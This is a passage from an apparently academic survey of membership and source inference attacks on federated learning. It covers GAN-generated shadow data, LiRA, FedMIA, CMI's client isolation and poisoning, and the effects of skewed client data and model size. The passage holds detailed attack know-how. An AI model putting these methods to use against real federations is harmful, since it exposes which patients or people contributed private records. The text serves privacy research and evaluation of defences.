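*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) also trains its imitations with information from the target, to reduce the high variation between ordinary shadow models. An insider in a federation could distil from any model it receives. Generated images would suit the unlabelled shadow set well, but the reference model would still need labelled records.

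### Enlarging a small sample

An attacker may start with a few real records. Liu, Jiang and Zhu (2023), in *Subject-Level Membership Inference Attack via Data Augmentation and Model Discrepancy*, train a GAN on such records and use its output to enlarge the attack data. Unlike the usual attack, theirs tries to determine whether a particular client trained on data from a given subject, such as a patient with records at several hospitals, even when other clients also hold that subject's data.

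A generator is better suited to this question than to record-level membership, because typical records are enough. To recognise a person's data in general, the attacker needs only the features that person's records share, so a generated record doesn't have to match one the client used.

The attack combines the outputs of the global model and the client's own model. A server has access to both, but an ordinary participant usually does not. As with LiRA's shadow models, the second output provides a baseline for interpreting the first. A confidence of 0.90 from the client's model means little alone, but if the global model gives 0.80 on the same record, the client's local training has probably favoured this subject. A global confidence of 0.95 makes it more likely that the subject's data came from elsewhere or that the record is simply easy.

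Liu and colleagues report an AUC 12.6% to 16.8% higher than that of a classical membership attack, on image and categorical data. Their attack used both a GAN and a second model's output, while the classical attack used neither. Much of the gain could therefore come from the second model, which would help an attacker with real data just as much. Accuracy on the generated data was at most 3.5% lower than on real test data, which shows that the generated records mostly depict what they should. However, a record can be easy to classify and still get an untypical confidence score.

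### Attacks on everyone and attacks on one client

*Membership inference attack and defense method in federated learning based on GAN* describes a class-level attack, which tries to expose the training data of all participants together, and a user-level attack, which targets one participant. Both reach an accuracy of over 90%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MIA-Leak*, describe the same two attacks and report very high accuracy on two benchmark datasets. They see the core problem as obtaining attack data with the same distribution as the training data, and they use a GAN to solve it.

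An attack accuracy above 90% is not evidence that generated records helped. If the non-members in the test belong to classes that the target client doesn't hold, a good classifier can reach 90% without detecting membership. If they belong to classes that the client does hold, an attack can reach 90% only when the target overfits heavily, and it can then do as well without a generator. The server attacks by Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez were about 90% accurate on images, apparently with real shadow records.

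More attack data is not always better. Banerjee, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *MIA-BAD*, found that an attack became more accurate when they compiled its training set batch by batch, which gave them fewer but higher-quality examples. The paper calls this attack set "batch-wise generated", but the method as they summarise it involves no generative model.

Averaging can explain such an improvement. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.80 on members and 0.70 on non-members, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. A threshold of 0.75 then classifies about 60% of single records correctly. If the attacker averages the confidence over batches of 16 independent records, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the same threshold classifies about 84% of batches correctly. But the result applies only to the batch as a whole, so the attacker has to know beforehand that all 16 records are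 members or that none is, which is rarely the case with a list of suspected members.

### What a generator can add

Let *m* be the membership of the suspect record, *W* all the models the attacker has seen, *A* the attacker's own data, and *S* a set of generated records. If the generator learned only from *W* and *A*, then

$$I(m;\, W, A, S) = I(m;\, W, A)$$

where *I* measures how much the listed items reduce uncertainty about *m*. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The generated records are a function of things the attacker already had, plus random numbers that have nothing to do with the suspect record. No test that uses them can beat the best possible test without them.

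Generated records add no information, but they may help the attacker find a better test, because it doesn't know the best possible one. LiRA's normal curves also add no information, but they improve the attack by letting the attacker make better use of a limited number of scores.

The clearest benefit of generated records is that they can fill in missing classes. For example, the global model has learned what a 7 looks like, so a generator can use it to produce images of 7s, and a participant who has none can train a shadow model on them. The images may be crude, but without them the participant would have to apply a rule learned on other digits to the 7s.

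Generated records can also help an attack classifier that has too few examples. A network with thousands of parameters may memorise 25 real records per class, and extra records between and around them make this harder. Using a simpler classifier is an easier remedy. When Xu and Tan replaced their four-layer network with logistic regression, the AUC of the online attack fell only from 0.822 to 0.803 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.959 to 0.956 on CIFAR-100.

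Generation cannot correct an unrepresentative sample. If the scores of real non-members have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 25 of them is typically off by about 0.4. A GAN trained on these 25 records reproduces the same error. With 10,000 generated records, the calculated standard error shrinks to 0.02 but the average is still off by about 0.4, so the attacker can no longer tell from the standard error how imprecise the estimate is.

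The equation no longer applies when the attacker sends generated records back into the federation. In the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, the forged records changed the victim's next update and so produced new information.

It also stops applying when the generator learned from outside data. Images from a generator trained on a large public collection contain no information about who is in the target's training set, but neither do real auxiliary records. Both help by showing how the model treats records it has not seen. A confidence of 0.97 is strong evidence of membership if unseen photographs of the same kind usually score 0.80, but it is no evidence if they usually score 0.97.

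### How generated records mislead the attack classifier

Mode collapse, in which a generator turns many random inputs into nearly the same output, makes members and non-members hard to tell apart. Suppose 10,000 generated images are slight variations on 50 pictures. However the attacker splits them in half, almost every held-out image has a near-copy in the training half. The shadow model assigns high confidence to both halves, so the attack classifier has little difference to learn from, even though every membership label is technically correct.

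In LiRA, the fitted curves become too narrow, which raises the false positive rate. If non-members' scores have a true mean of 2 and a true standard deviation of 1, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 5.09. An attacker who estimates the standard deviation as 0.5 will set the threshold at 3.55. About 6% of non-members score above that, so the actual false positive rate is some sixty times what the attacker intended.

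Generated records that are too easy cause the attack to miss real members, the opposite of the false accusations that wrong class labels produce. A generator that maximises the global model's confidence produces images on which that model is already nearly certain. In a shadow model started from the global model, average confidence might be 0.98 on the held-back images and 0.995 on the training images. A threshold halfway between them is about 0.99, and real members, at 0.97 in the earlier example, mostly fall below it.

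Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured how much generated records can look like members, using language models outside federated learning. They attacked GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters whose training texts are known. On Wikipedia articles, an attack based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.66 when the non-members were written by humans. They then replaced each non-member with a text that another model, Llama 3.1, had generated from the same first 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The AUC fell to 0.20, which means that in four out of five pairs, the generated text looked more like training data to the attack than the real training text did.

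A language model writes by choosing probable words, so the text it generates has a low loss. A GAN trained against a classifier's confidence also tends to generate records with a low loss.

Comparing the target with one reference model, where LiRA uses many, removed the problem in some cases. In the Wikipedia test, this kind of attack had an AUC of 0.61 with human-written non-members, 0.59 with text from Llama 3.1 and 0.61 with text from GPT-3.5. The AUC fell to 0.06 when the target, GPT-Neo, had written the non-members. A reference model seems able to correct for text that is easy for every model to predict, but not for text made to suit the target. The GAN attacks on federations face the harder case because they train their generators against the target.

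The most harmful arrangement is to draw all the members from real records and all the non-members from generated ones, or the reverse. For example, a participant might use its local model as the shadow model and its own records as the members, then generate the non-members. The attack classifier would learn to tell real records from generated ones. It could score very well in the attacker's own tests, but every real record whose membership was in question would resemble the members. To avoid this, the attacker has to include both real and generated records in each group.

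### Pretrained diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a text description. The description also supplies a class label, since the attacker can ask for "an image of an apple". The attacker does not need to train a GAN and can draw on what the diffusion model learned from its large training collection.

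*Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a generator in place of the clients' data. Clients communicate only once and train no model. Each client uses a fixed encoder to turn each image *x* into a unit vector *z(x)*, averages these vectors, and sends the server the average's direction *r* and length *ρ*. The server generates images that match this summary and trains the shared classifier on them.

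Multiplying the two uploaded values gives the exact average of the client's features:

$$\bar{z} = \rho\, r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z(x_j)$$

Tong and colleagues tested whether a server could tell from this average that a candidate image had contributed to it. They adapted LiRA, but simulated averages instead of training shadow models:

1. The server generates reference images from the client's upload and computes their average features, $\mu$.
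2. It draws *n* − 1 references at random and adds the candidate, which gives an "in" average. Replacing the candidate with another reference gives an "out" average. It makes 128 such pairs for each of five possible values of *n*, because it doesn't know the true one.
3. For each average, real or simulated, it computes $t = (z - \mu)\cdot(\bar{z} - \mu)$, where *z* is the candidate's features. This number is large when the average leans towards the candidate.
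4. It fits normal curves to the "in" and "out" values and calculates how much better the real upload fits the "in" curves.

In one version a client uploads a single average over all its images, and in the other it uploads one average per class. The table shows the attack's AUC for different numbers of images per class.

| Dataset and upload | 2 images | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
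| DomainNet, one average | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| DomainNet, one per class | 0.761 | 0.691 | 0.603 | 0.556 | 0.535 |
| PACS, one average | 0.501 | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.518 | 0.511 |
| PACS, one per class | 0.623 | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.599 | 0.567 |
| OfficeHome, one average | 0.560 | 0.527 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.510 |
| OfficeHome, one per class | 0.847 | 0.743 | 0.608 | 0.557 | 0.528 |

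The number of images in each average explains most of the pattern. With two images per class, a member makes up half of its class average but only a fortieth of the client's overall average in the 20-class DomainNet test. A class average over 32 DomainNet images leaks about as little (0.535) as an overall average over 40 (0.528). PACS fits less well, since an overall average over 14 images gave 0.501 and a class average over 16 gave 0.599.

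Poor references may also produce an AUC near 0.5. Tong and colleagues measured the distance between the encoded features of generated and real images, so a lower score means a closer match. Given only a class name, the generator scored 1.59 on DomainNet's photographs but 5.36 on its quick line drawings. Adding the client's upload lowered the score for drawings to 2.57 and barely changed the score for photographs, at 1.65. A general image generator therefore matches some kinds of data much better than others, and hospital scans may be among those it matches poorly, like the drawings. The stronger attack, which used class-level uploads, also had closer-matching references on average.

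Building references from the upload also has the drawback that it can weaken the evidence of membership. If the candidate makes up half of a class average, the generated images probably resemble it, which moves $\mu$ towards *z* and shrinks both factors in *t*. An attack using references from an independent source might reveal more than this one did.

The class labels are also less certain than the method suggests. For training the shared classifier, Tong and colleagues keep an image only if the encoder assigns it to the requested class with enough confidence. To obtain 3,840 DomainNet images, the server generated about 8,500, so more than half failed this check. Nearly half still failed at the loosest confidence setting, which suggests that the encoder assigned many of them to a different class. The attack used unfiltered images, so it kept the difficult ones, including some with wrong labels.

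The attack also provides little evidence about federations that exchange models over many rounds, because there the server receives trained parameters and can follow them over time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that resampling the same references doesn't make up for having few of them, because it increases the number of simulated averages but not the number of independent images.

Another recent approach uses no shadow data. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) considers chip makers who jointly train a model to outline circuit structures in microscope images. Public images don't match the private ones closely enough for shadow training, but layouts of standard circuit components are widely available. The attacker intercepts a client's update, takes a known layout as the correct answer, and adjusts a random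 image until training on it would produce a similar update. If the layout is of the right kind, the reconstructed image should match it well.

In a federation of two clients with 50 images each, this inferred the type of circuit a client held, distinguishing metal layers from diffusion layers (a part of the chip, unrelated to diffusion models) and older from newer manufacturing processes. The label is known and the image is unknown, which is the reverse of the usual difficulty with generated records. The clients' images were also simulations, so real microscope images might be harder to reconstruct.

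### Comparisons with equal amounts of real data

To measure what generated records contribute, an experiment must replace them with real ones and keep the rest of the attack the same. Shokri and colleagues compared attacks that used real and synthetic shadow data, but the attacks also differed in the number of records and shadow models.

*Synthetic is all you need* (2023) studies a closer case, in which the target is a generator trained on private records and offered as a source of synthetic data. The attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. In the baseline, the attacker builds shadow datasets from real records with the same distribution as the private ones. In the alternative, the attacker builds them from the target's own output and trains the same kind of attack classifier. The paper argues that the attacker doesn't need real auxiliary data. However,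 these synthetic records come from a model trained directly on the private data to imitate it, whereas an attacker in a federation has to train a generator against a classifier.

Tong and colleagues did not run a version of their attack with real reference images. Liu and colleagues compared generated and real data by how accurately a model classified them, which doesn't measure how useful they are for training an attack. The accuracy of over 90% for the class-level and user-level attacks is compared with random guessing.

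A direct test in a federation would run the same attack with 1,000 real records, with those 1,000 plus 9,000 generated ones, and with 10,000 real ones, and compare the share of members found at a low false positive rate. If adding the generated records did not improve on the 1,000 real records alone, the generator would have added nothing. If it brought the result close to that of 10,000 real records, generated records would be a substitute for the data that attackers lack.

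## When clients hold different data

Even an attacker with plenty of real records may have records unlike the target client's. Its shadow models show how a model behaves after training on the attacker's data, but in a non-IID federation the target has trained on a different mix, so the attacker's estimates are less reliable. However, a client with narrow data also tends to overfit, and its model treats its own kind of record very differently from other clients' records, which helps an attacker. In published results, non-IID data sometimes weakens attacks and sometimes strengthens them, depending largely on what the attacker compares the target with and which non-members the test includes.

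### Shadow models trained on the wrong mix

In the earlier LiRA example, shadow models averaged 4 with the record and 2 without it, so a score of 3.8 was about five times as likely for a member. Suppose that models trained on the target client's kind of data, but without this record, would really average 3.5. The ratio becomes

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.8-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.8-3.5)^2/2}} = \frac{e^{-0.02}}{e^{-0.045}} \approx 1.03$$

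The apparent evidence of membership came entirely from shadow models that imitated the target badly. An attacker who started from even odds would put the probability of membership at 83%, when it should be 51%. The mismatch also makes the attacker's threshold too low. The attacker would label any record scoring above 5.09 a member, expecting a false positive rate of 0.1%, but about 5.6% of non-members would score higher than that.

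A difference in class proportions can cause a shift of this size. If a model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule, its odds for a class are proportional to the odds of that class in its training data, as long as the other classes keep their relative proportions. In a balanced shadow set with ten classes, the odds of a cat are 1 to 9. If cats make up a third of the client's data, the odds are 1 to 2, which is 4.5 times as high. LiRA's score is the logarithm of the odds, so it rises by log 4.5, or about 1.5, on cat images the client never used. Members' scores may rise too. If their average went from 4 to 5.5, the likelihood ratio at a score of 3.8 would be 0.25, which is evidence against membership.

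Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, observed this bias in a model trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with many cats and trucks. On pictures of horses, the model gave an average probability of 0.57 to "horse", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.07 to "truck". When they trained reference models on data with a different distribution from the target's, the gap between the target's predictions and the reference models' predictions no longer separated members from non-members. *Res-MIA* (2026), which presents an attack that needs no training, lists the need for similar data among the limitations of shadow-model attacks.

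### Why narrow data can leak more

Source inference shows the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues derive the probability that client *k* supplied a record *z* as

$$P(k \mid z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{out}(z) - \ell_k(z)}{\gamma} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the loss under the client's local model, and $\ell_{out}$ is the loss expected from models that did not train on the record. The prior probability $\lambda$ is $1/K$ for $K$ clients, $\gamma$ describes how random the training is, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a probability. The expectation is over the other training records and their owners. With ten clients, the probability stays at 10% if the two losses are equal, and rises to 69% if the client's loss is lower by 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.5.

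To vary how much the clients differed, Hu and colleagues drew each client's share of the classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the skew. At α = 100 all clients have almost the same mix, and at α = 0.1 many have mainly one or two classes. They then tried to trace 100 training records from each of ten clients. The table shows the success rate under federated averaging, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

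| | α = 100, one local pass | α = 100, ten passes | α = 0.1, one pass | α = 0.1, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.1% | 13.5% | 58.4% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| Shopping records | 15.6% | 28.2% | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| Synthetic records | 19.2% | 18.9% | 53.6% | 51.7% |

Each figure is the best of twenty rounds, and the best of twenty random guesses at 1,000 records would also be nearly 12%. The attack therefore found almost nothing when clients had the same mix of digits, but it found a great deal on CIFAR-10 after ten local passes. Class labels could not have helped on CIFAR-10, because all clients held the same classes, so the local models must have memorised individual images.

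The uneven split of classes between clients is a simpler explanation for the high figures at α = 0.1. If one client holds most of the 7s, an attacker can name that client as the source of every 7 and usually be right. By a rough calculation, an attacker who knew each client's mix of classes and ignored the models would find the source about half the time at this level of skew.

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, which they measure as the gap between a local model's accuracy on its own training records and its accuracy on a test set with all classes. This measure cannot show that training on fewer classes makes a model memorise more, because the gap can be large without any memorisation. If a client had only deer images, a model that answered "deer" to every image would be 100% accurate on the client's training records and 10% accurate on a balanced CIFAR-10 test set, a gap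 of 90 points.

Recognising a record's class does not establish that the record was used in training. This matters for membership inference, including the GAN attack by Chen and colleagues. It hardly matters for source inference, where the record is already known to be a member and the attacker can fairly use its class to find the client that owns it.

The same pattern appeared when clients sent only their predictions on a public dataset. The server trained a student model to imitate each client and compared the students' losses. On CIFAR-100, with one local pass, the success rate rose from 18.2% at α = 100 to 40.3% at α = 0.1. There is also some evidence of this pattern in membership inference. Bai and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a participant attacked models that predict brain age, and the attack revealed more when the participants' data were skewed.

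### A small attack set and a client that is often absent

Zheng and Li (2023), in *CMI*, object to two assumptions behind earlier attacks such as CS-MIA. The first is that the server has a large auxiliary dataset resembling the target client's data, although most such data are private. The second is that the server can select the target client in every round. If a server randomly picks 10 of 100 clients in each of 100 rounds, the probability of picking a given client every time is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a client picked every time would know that something was wrong.

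The paper allows the server 16 rounds with the target, two standard deviations above the average of ten. It gives a probability of about 2% that an honest server would pick a given client at least that often. The exact binomial figure is 4%, so about four of the 100 clients would reach 16 rounds by chance.

The server's only data are 200 suspect records, half of them members. In each of the 16 rounds, the server isolates the target client by returning the client's own previous model instead of the global one. From about a third of the way through, before returning that model, the server trains it to misclassify each suspect record as the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. As in the active attack by Nasr and colleagues, the client's training then corrects these errors mainly for members.

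After the last round, the server can judge the scores by training 256 shadow models on records from the suspect list and setting a threshold for each record. It can also cluster the 200 scores into two groups, without any shadow models, and label the group with the better scores as members.

With IID clients, the shadow models' average accuracy ranged from 90.3% to 98.3% across four datasets, and clustering's ranged from 86.0% to 99.8%. Each method was more accurate on two of the datasets. When Zheng and Li gave each client data from only half of the classes, clustering did better in most cases, with accuracies between 88.3% and 99.3%. They attribute this to the shadow models no longer behaving like the target.

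These last figures do not prove that label skew fails to protect a client, because the test also became easier. All 100 members belonged to classes the client held, while the 100 non-members came from every class. An attacker who labelled every record from the client's classes a member would be right about all the members and half of the non-members, reaching 75% accuracy without any evidence of membership. When clients trained with added noise, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was exactly 75.0%, so it was probably detecting only classes by then.

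Without the noise, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.3%. If it correctly dismissed all 50 non-members from other classes, it was right about 84% of the time on the other 150 records, two-thirds of which were members. That is well above what guessing from labels alone could achieve, but not clearly better than the 86.0% with IID clients, so this experiment gives little reason to think that skew increased the leakage of individual records.

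The shadow models may also have contributed less than the results suggest. When Zheng and Li repeated the attack with only 20 suspects, it was still between 83% and 100% accurate, even though shadow models trained on about ten records can hardly resemble a client with 500. The isolation and the poisoning must have separated members from non-members so widely that a crude threshold was enough. Clustering also assumes that the list contains a good number of both groups. If only two of 200 suspects were members, the clusters might instead separate common classes from rare ones.

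### Other clients as ready-made references

A server already has models that probably did not train on the suspect record, namely those of the other clients. *FedMIA* uses them in place of shadow models, which removes the need for auxiliary data and for extra training. The server follows the protocol and runs this test:

1. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss on the suspect record under the global model. For every client *k* it then measures how closely the client's update $I_k$ points in the same direction:

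$$M_k = \frac{\langle I_k, \nabla \ell(w; x, y)\rangle}{\lVert I_k\rVert\,\lVert \nabla \ell(w; x, y)\rVert}$$

2. It fits a normal curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, to the values of the other clients. It leaves out any client more than three standard deviations above their mean, since that client may hold the record itself.
3. It computes the share of this curve that lies below the target's value, averages the result over all rounds, and accuses if the average exceeds a threshold.

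As in offline LiRA, the server estimates only the distribution of non-members' scores. Suppose the other clients' scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target's score is 0.04. The target is two standard deviations above the mean, so its result for this round is 0.977. A non-member would reach that value in about one round in 44, but its results should average about 0.5 over many rounds if it is otherwise like the other clients.

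The filter in the second step cannot work in the main experiments, which had ten clients. Among nine numbers, none can be more than √8, or about 2.83, standard deviations above their mean. This is below the filter's cutoff, so the server would never exclude a client. The filter needs at least twelve clients to have any effect. Its failure does little harm if each record belongs to only one client. When another client holds the suspect record, that client's high value correctly makes the target look less suspicious. But if two hospitals hold the same patient's record, one hospital's copy would make the other's harder to detect.

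The server can also use the loss instead of the gradient's direction. The table shows the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, with and without the other clients as references.

| | IID | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over the rounds, target client only | 25.3% | 27.0% | 59.6% | 96.2% |
| Loss, with other clients as references | 53.8% | 55.1% | 78.6% | 99.3% |
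| Gradient direction, target client only | 54.7% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Gradient direction, with other clients as references | 67.0% | 66.8% | 83.1% | 98.4% |

All four attacks improved as the clients' data became more skewed, but the benefit of the references shrank from 28 percentage points to 3 for the loss and from 12 to 4 for the gradient's direction. At α = 0.1, though, there was little room left for improvement. The smaller benefit agrees with Bai and colleagues' remark that models from non-target clients help particularly when clients have similar data. For example, if the target is the only client with pictures of a certain skin disease, the others' updates show how models behave without any such pictures, but not how the target's model would have behaved without one particular picture.

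*FedMIA* acknowledges that an attacker could infer membership from the label alone if a client held a single class. Labels alone cannot explain the paper's results at α = 0.1, because the non-members included unused test images of every class, and a label-based attack would have wrongly classified all those in the client's classes as members. But about four in five non-members were other clients' training images, and under heavy skew most of these belong to other classes and are easy to rule out.

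The test had about 5,500 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows about five false positives. If only 100 of the non-members resembled the client's data, five false positives among them would be a rate of 5%. The attack was therefore easier at α = 0.1 than with IID clients, even at the same nominal false positive rate. A fairer comparison would draw non-members with the same mix of classes as the client's data.

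### References made from the target itself

Shi and colleagues studied federated distillation, in which clients share their predictions on a public dataset but not their model parameters. The server receives less information than in federated averaging. It cannot select a shadow set that matches a client's mix of classes because it lacks that information, and the public data may be unlabeled. Shi and colleagues adapted offline LiRA to this setting in two ways.

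The cooperative version uses other clients as references if their mix of classes is similar to the target's. To estimate a client's mix, the server averages the client's predictions over public records drawn evenly from all classes. This relies on the same bias that made the cat-heavy model label horses as cats. For one system on CIFAR-10, the largest error in any class's estimated share averaged 3 percentage points when clients had similar data and 16 when their data was very skewed. The server then keeps the clients whose estimated mix is close enough to the target's, adds the suspect record to the public dataset, and compares the target's prediction on that record with those of the remaining clients.

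With ten clients at α = 10, the attack found 20% to 22% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the system, but only 2% to 3% on a dataset of clothing images. The attack needs enough clients that resemble the target. It selects them by class labels alone, so two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but very different scanners would count as similar.

When no other client is similar enough, the server can build reference models from the target. It trains 32 student models to copy the target's predictions on random parts of the public dataset, leaving out the suspect records. The students learn the target's preference for certain classes from its predictions, but they are not trained on its private records. Their predictions should match the target's on non-members, while the target will be noticeably more confident than the students on some members. Distilled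 models played the same role in Xu and Tan's offline attack.

The table gives the share of members found in the system where this attack worked best. The clients held CIFAR-10 images in every case.

| Public dataset and false positive rate | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 34.6% | 25.9% | 11.3% |
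| CIFAR-100, 0.1% | 10.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

Public images of other classes were nearly as useful to the attacker as matching ones at a false positive rate of 1%, but much less useful at 0.1%. The mismatch therefore mainly affected the attacker's most confident predictions, as it did in the centralised tests by Carlini and colleagues. These figures come from the first round of collaboration, after twenty local passes. The attack weakened in later rounds and then levelled off.

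Skewed data made this attack weaker but made the attacks in *FedMIA* stronger. Shi and colleagues explain that a model trained on skewed data gives high probabilities to its dominant classes for members and non-members alike, which leaves less of a difference to detect. Much of the disagreement between the papers probably comes from their choice of reference models. Shi and colleagues compare the target with a student model that shares its bias, which removes most of the advantage of recognising the client's classes. *FedMIA* compares the target with other clients, which do not share that bias, so the advantage remains in the score. The server in Shi and colleagues' attack also had access only to predictions from one round, while the server in *FedMIA* had model updates from up to 300 rounds.

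Both versions require the server to put the suspect record into the public dataset, where every client can see it. If the record is a patient's scan, the attack discloses it to all the other hospitals. The hospital that holds the scan might also recognise it and decline to answer.

### The number of clients and how often they take part

Adding clients dilutes what a participant can see in the average, but it gives a server more models to compare. *FedMIA* found that the share of members identified tended to rise with the number of clients, which ranges from 5 to 30 in the paper's chart but from 2 to 20 in its text. The extra models may not explain the rise, because the loss-based attack, which ignores other clients, also improved. With only two clients, the method would not work, because the server would have only one other model for reference and could not estimate the spread needed to fit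 a curve.

How much a client's update stands out in the sum also depends on whether the clients pull in the same direction. Arroyo Galende, Apellániz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Privacy*, compare the length of the target's weighted update *u* with the length of the whole sum. If *B* is the sum of the other updates, *r* is the length of *B* divided by that of *u*, and *c* is the cosine of the angle between them, then

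$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert u+B\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2+2rc}}$$

If 100 clients send equally long updates in the same direction, each update is 1/100 as long as their sum. If the updates are all at right angles to each other, each is 1/10 as long as the sum. Clients with different data might therefore be easier to detect in a large federation than the number of clients suggests. Updates can also point in opposite directions and cancel, and noise may then hide what remains.

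Arroyo Galende and colleagues simulated five clients that trained an image generator on pictures of tissue. They counted a client as at risk in a round if its update was at least a tenth the length of the summed updates and also improved the model's fit to the client's own images. When the clients' data were IID, the share at risk fell from 100% to zero by about round 10 of 20. When each client held different classes, the share stayed at 100% throughout. When every client except the target had inverted images, the share varied between about 32% and 100%.

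The five updates were similar in length, so the length condition was almost certain to be met and the results depended on whether the fit improved. A client that is the only one holding a class will improve the model's fit to that whole class, including images it never used, and no attacker tried to distinguish those images from the ones it trained on. The results therefore show that a client with distinctive data repeatedly has a detectable effect on the model, but not that anyone could identify its individual records.

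Even a server collects less information when clients participate irregularly. The main experiments in *FedMIA* had all ten clients in every round. If a server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, the target would appear in only about 30 of 300 rounds, each time alongside different references. Zheng and Li found that when the server selected the target 25 times instead of 16, the accuracy of clustering rose from 86.3% to 97.3% on the Texas hospital records and from 86.0% to 93.2% on CIFAR-10. But an honest server would select a given client that often only about once in 75,000 training runs, so a client that kept count would have good reason to be suspicious.

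## Large networks, mixed architectures and the cost of imitation

An attacker with suitable records still needs the computing power to train shadow models. A larger network has more room to memorise individual records, but its shadow models also take more computation to train. Even if an attacker lacks the computing power to imitate a model, that model may still leak a great deal to an attack that needs no shadow models.

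### Model size and leakage

In *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2023) trained federations of ten clients with image classifiers of four sizes, from 30,000 to 1.6 million parameters. They attacked each client's final model with a threshold on the loss. On all three datasets, the attacker's average advantage rose with model size. (One figure caption calls this correlation negative, which contradicts the results.) Clients with less data also leaked more. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithm of the number of images a client had and the attacker's advantage was −0.62 for the smallest networks and −0.87 for the largest.

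Much larger models show the same pattern if the amount of training data stays fixed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 shadow models per attack. When they trained every model on the same number of texts, about 8.3 million, the share of members found rose steadily with model size.

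When Hayes and colleagues gave each model 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, the AUC rose and fell as the models grew. It was 0.59 at 10 million parameters, 0.70 at 85 million, 0.55 at 489 million, 0.65 at 604 million and 0.55 at about 1 billion. Training details may explain part of this variation. After one pass over its data, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.68 in one experiment and 0.57 in another, a difference Hayes and colleagues attribute to different learning rates.

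A federated client is closer to the fixed-data case. A hospital, for example, has the same number of scans whichever network the federation chooses, so a larger network will probably leak more about those scans.

### Clients with models of different sizes

Some clients cannot train a model as large as the server wants. In their main experiments, Németh and colleagues study federations in which such clients train a smaller part of the server's network. The network is an image classifier that processes each image through parallel channels. Each layer has a filter for every pair of input and output channels, so a client with half the channels holds about a quarter of the layer's filters. The server sends the client this part of its model and averages the returned values back into the same positions.

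The paper compares nine ways of choosing the channels. The small clients can all share one set, divide into four groups with a set each, or have individual sets. Each set can stay fixed or change every round, and its channels can be adjacent or random. Two of the nine methods, HeteroFL and FDropout, already existed. HeteroFL always gives every small client the same block, while FDropout draws a new random set for each client in each round.

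The server's model had 100,000 parameters, and the smaller client model had 30,000. Two, five or eight of the ten clients trained the large model, and the rest, which had the least data, trained the small one. Every client had the same mix of classes but a different number of images, typically between 1,000 and 10,000. Training ran for 150 rounds, with one local pass per round.

Németh and colleagues then ran three black-box attacks on the last model each client sent: a loss-threshold attack, offline LiRA with 16 shadow models, and an attack that distils the target model and tracks a record's loss over 25 passes of the distillation. The attacker took its auxiliary data from the other nine clients, which is more data than a server would normally have.

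Averaged over the three attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.508 to 0.531 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.516 to 0.539 on CIFAR-100. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. Its mixed federations had two large clients.

| | Client accuracy | Server accuracy | Average AUC | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clients small | 68.8% | 69.0% | 0.516 | 0.508 |
| All clients large | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0.527 | 0.518 |
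| HeteroFL | 69.2% | 77.8% | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Four groups, fixed random channels | 67.4% | 78.2% | 0.515 | 0.507 |
| FDropout | 40.6% | 76.3% | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| One shared set, redrawn every round | 32.3% | 77.3% | 0.508 | 0.503 |

Németh and colleagues conclude that randomness in choosing the channels improves privacy while accuracy stays competitive. The server's accuracy did stay competitive, but the methods with the lowest AUC left clients with models that misclassified most images. A client that receives a new part of the network every round has little time to fit it to its own data, so the model has little to leak. The four fixed groups worked better, raising the server's accuracy by nine percentage points over a federation of small models with no measurable increase in leakage.

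Even that advantage may depend on clients having similar data. On handwritten characters divided by writer, a non-IID split, HeteroFL with two large clients leaked slightly more than a federation in which every client had the large model.

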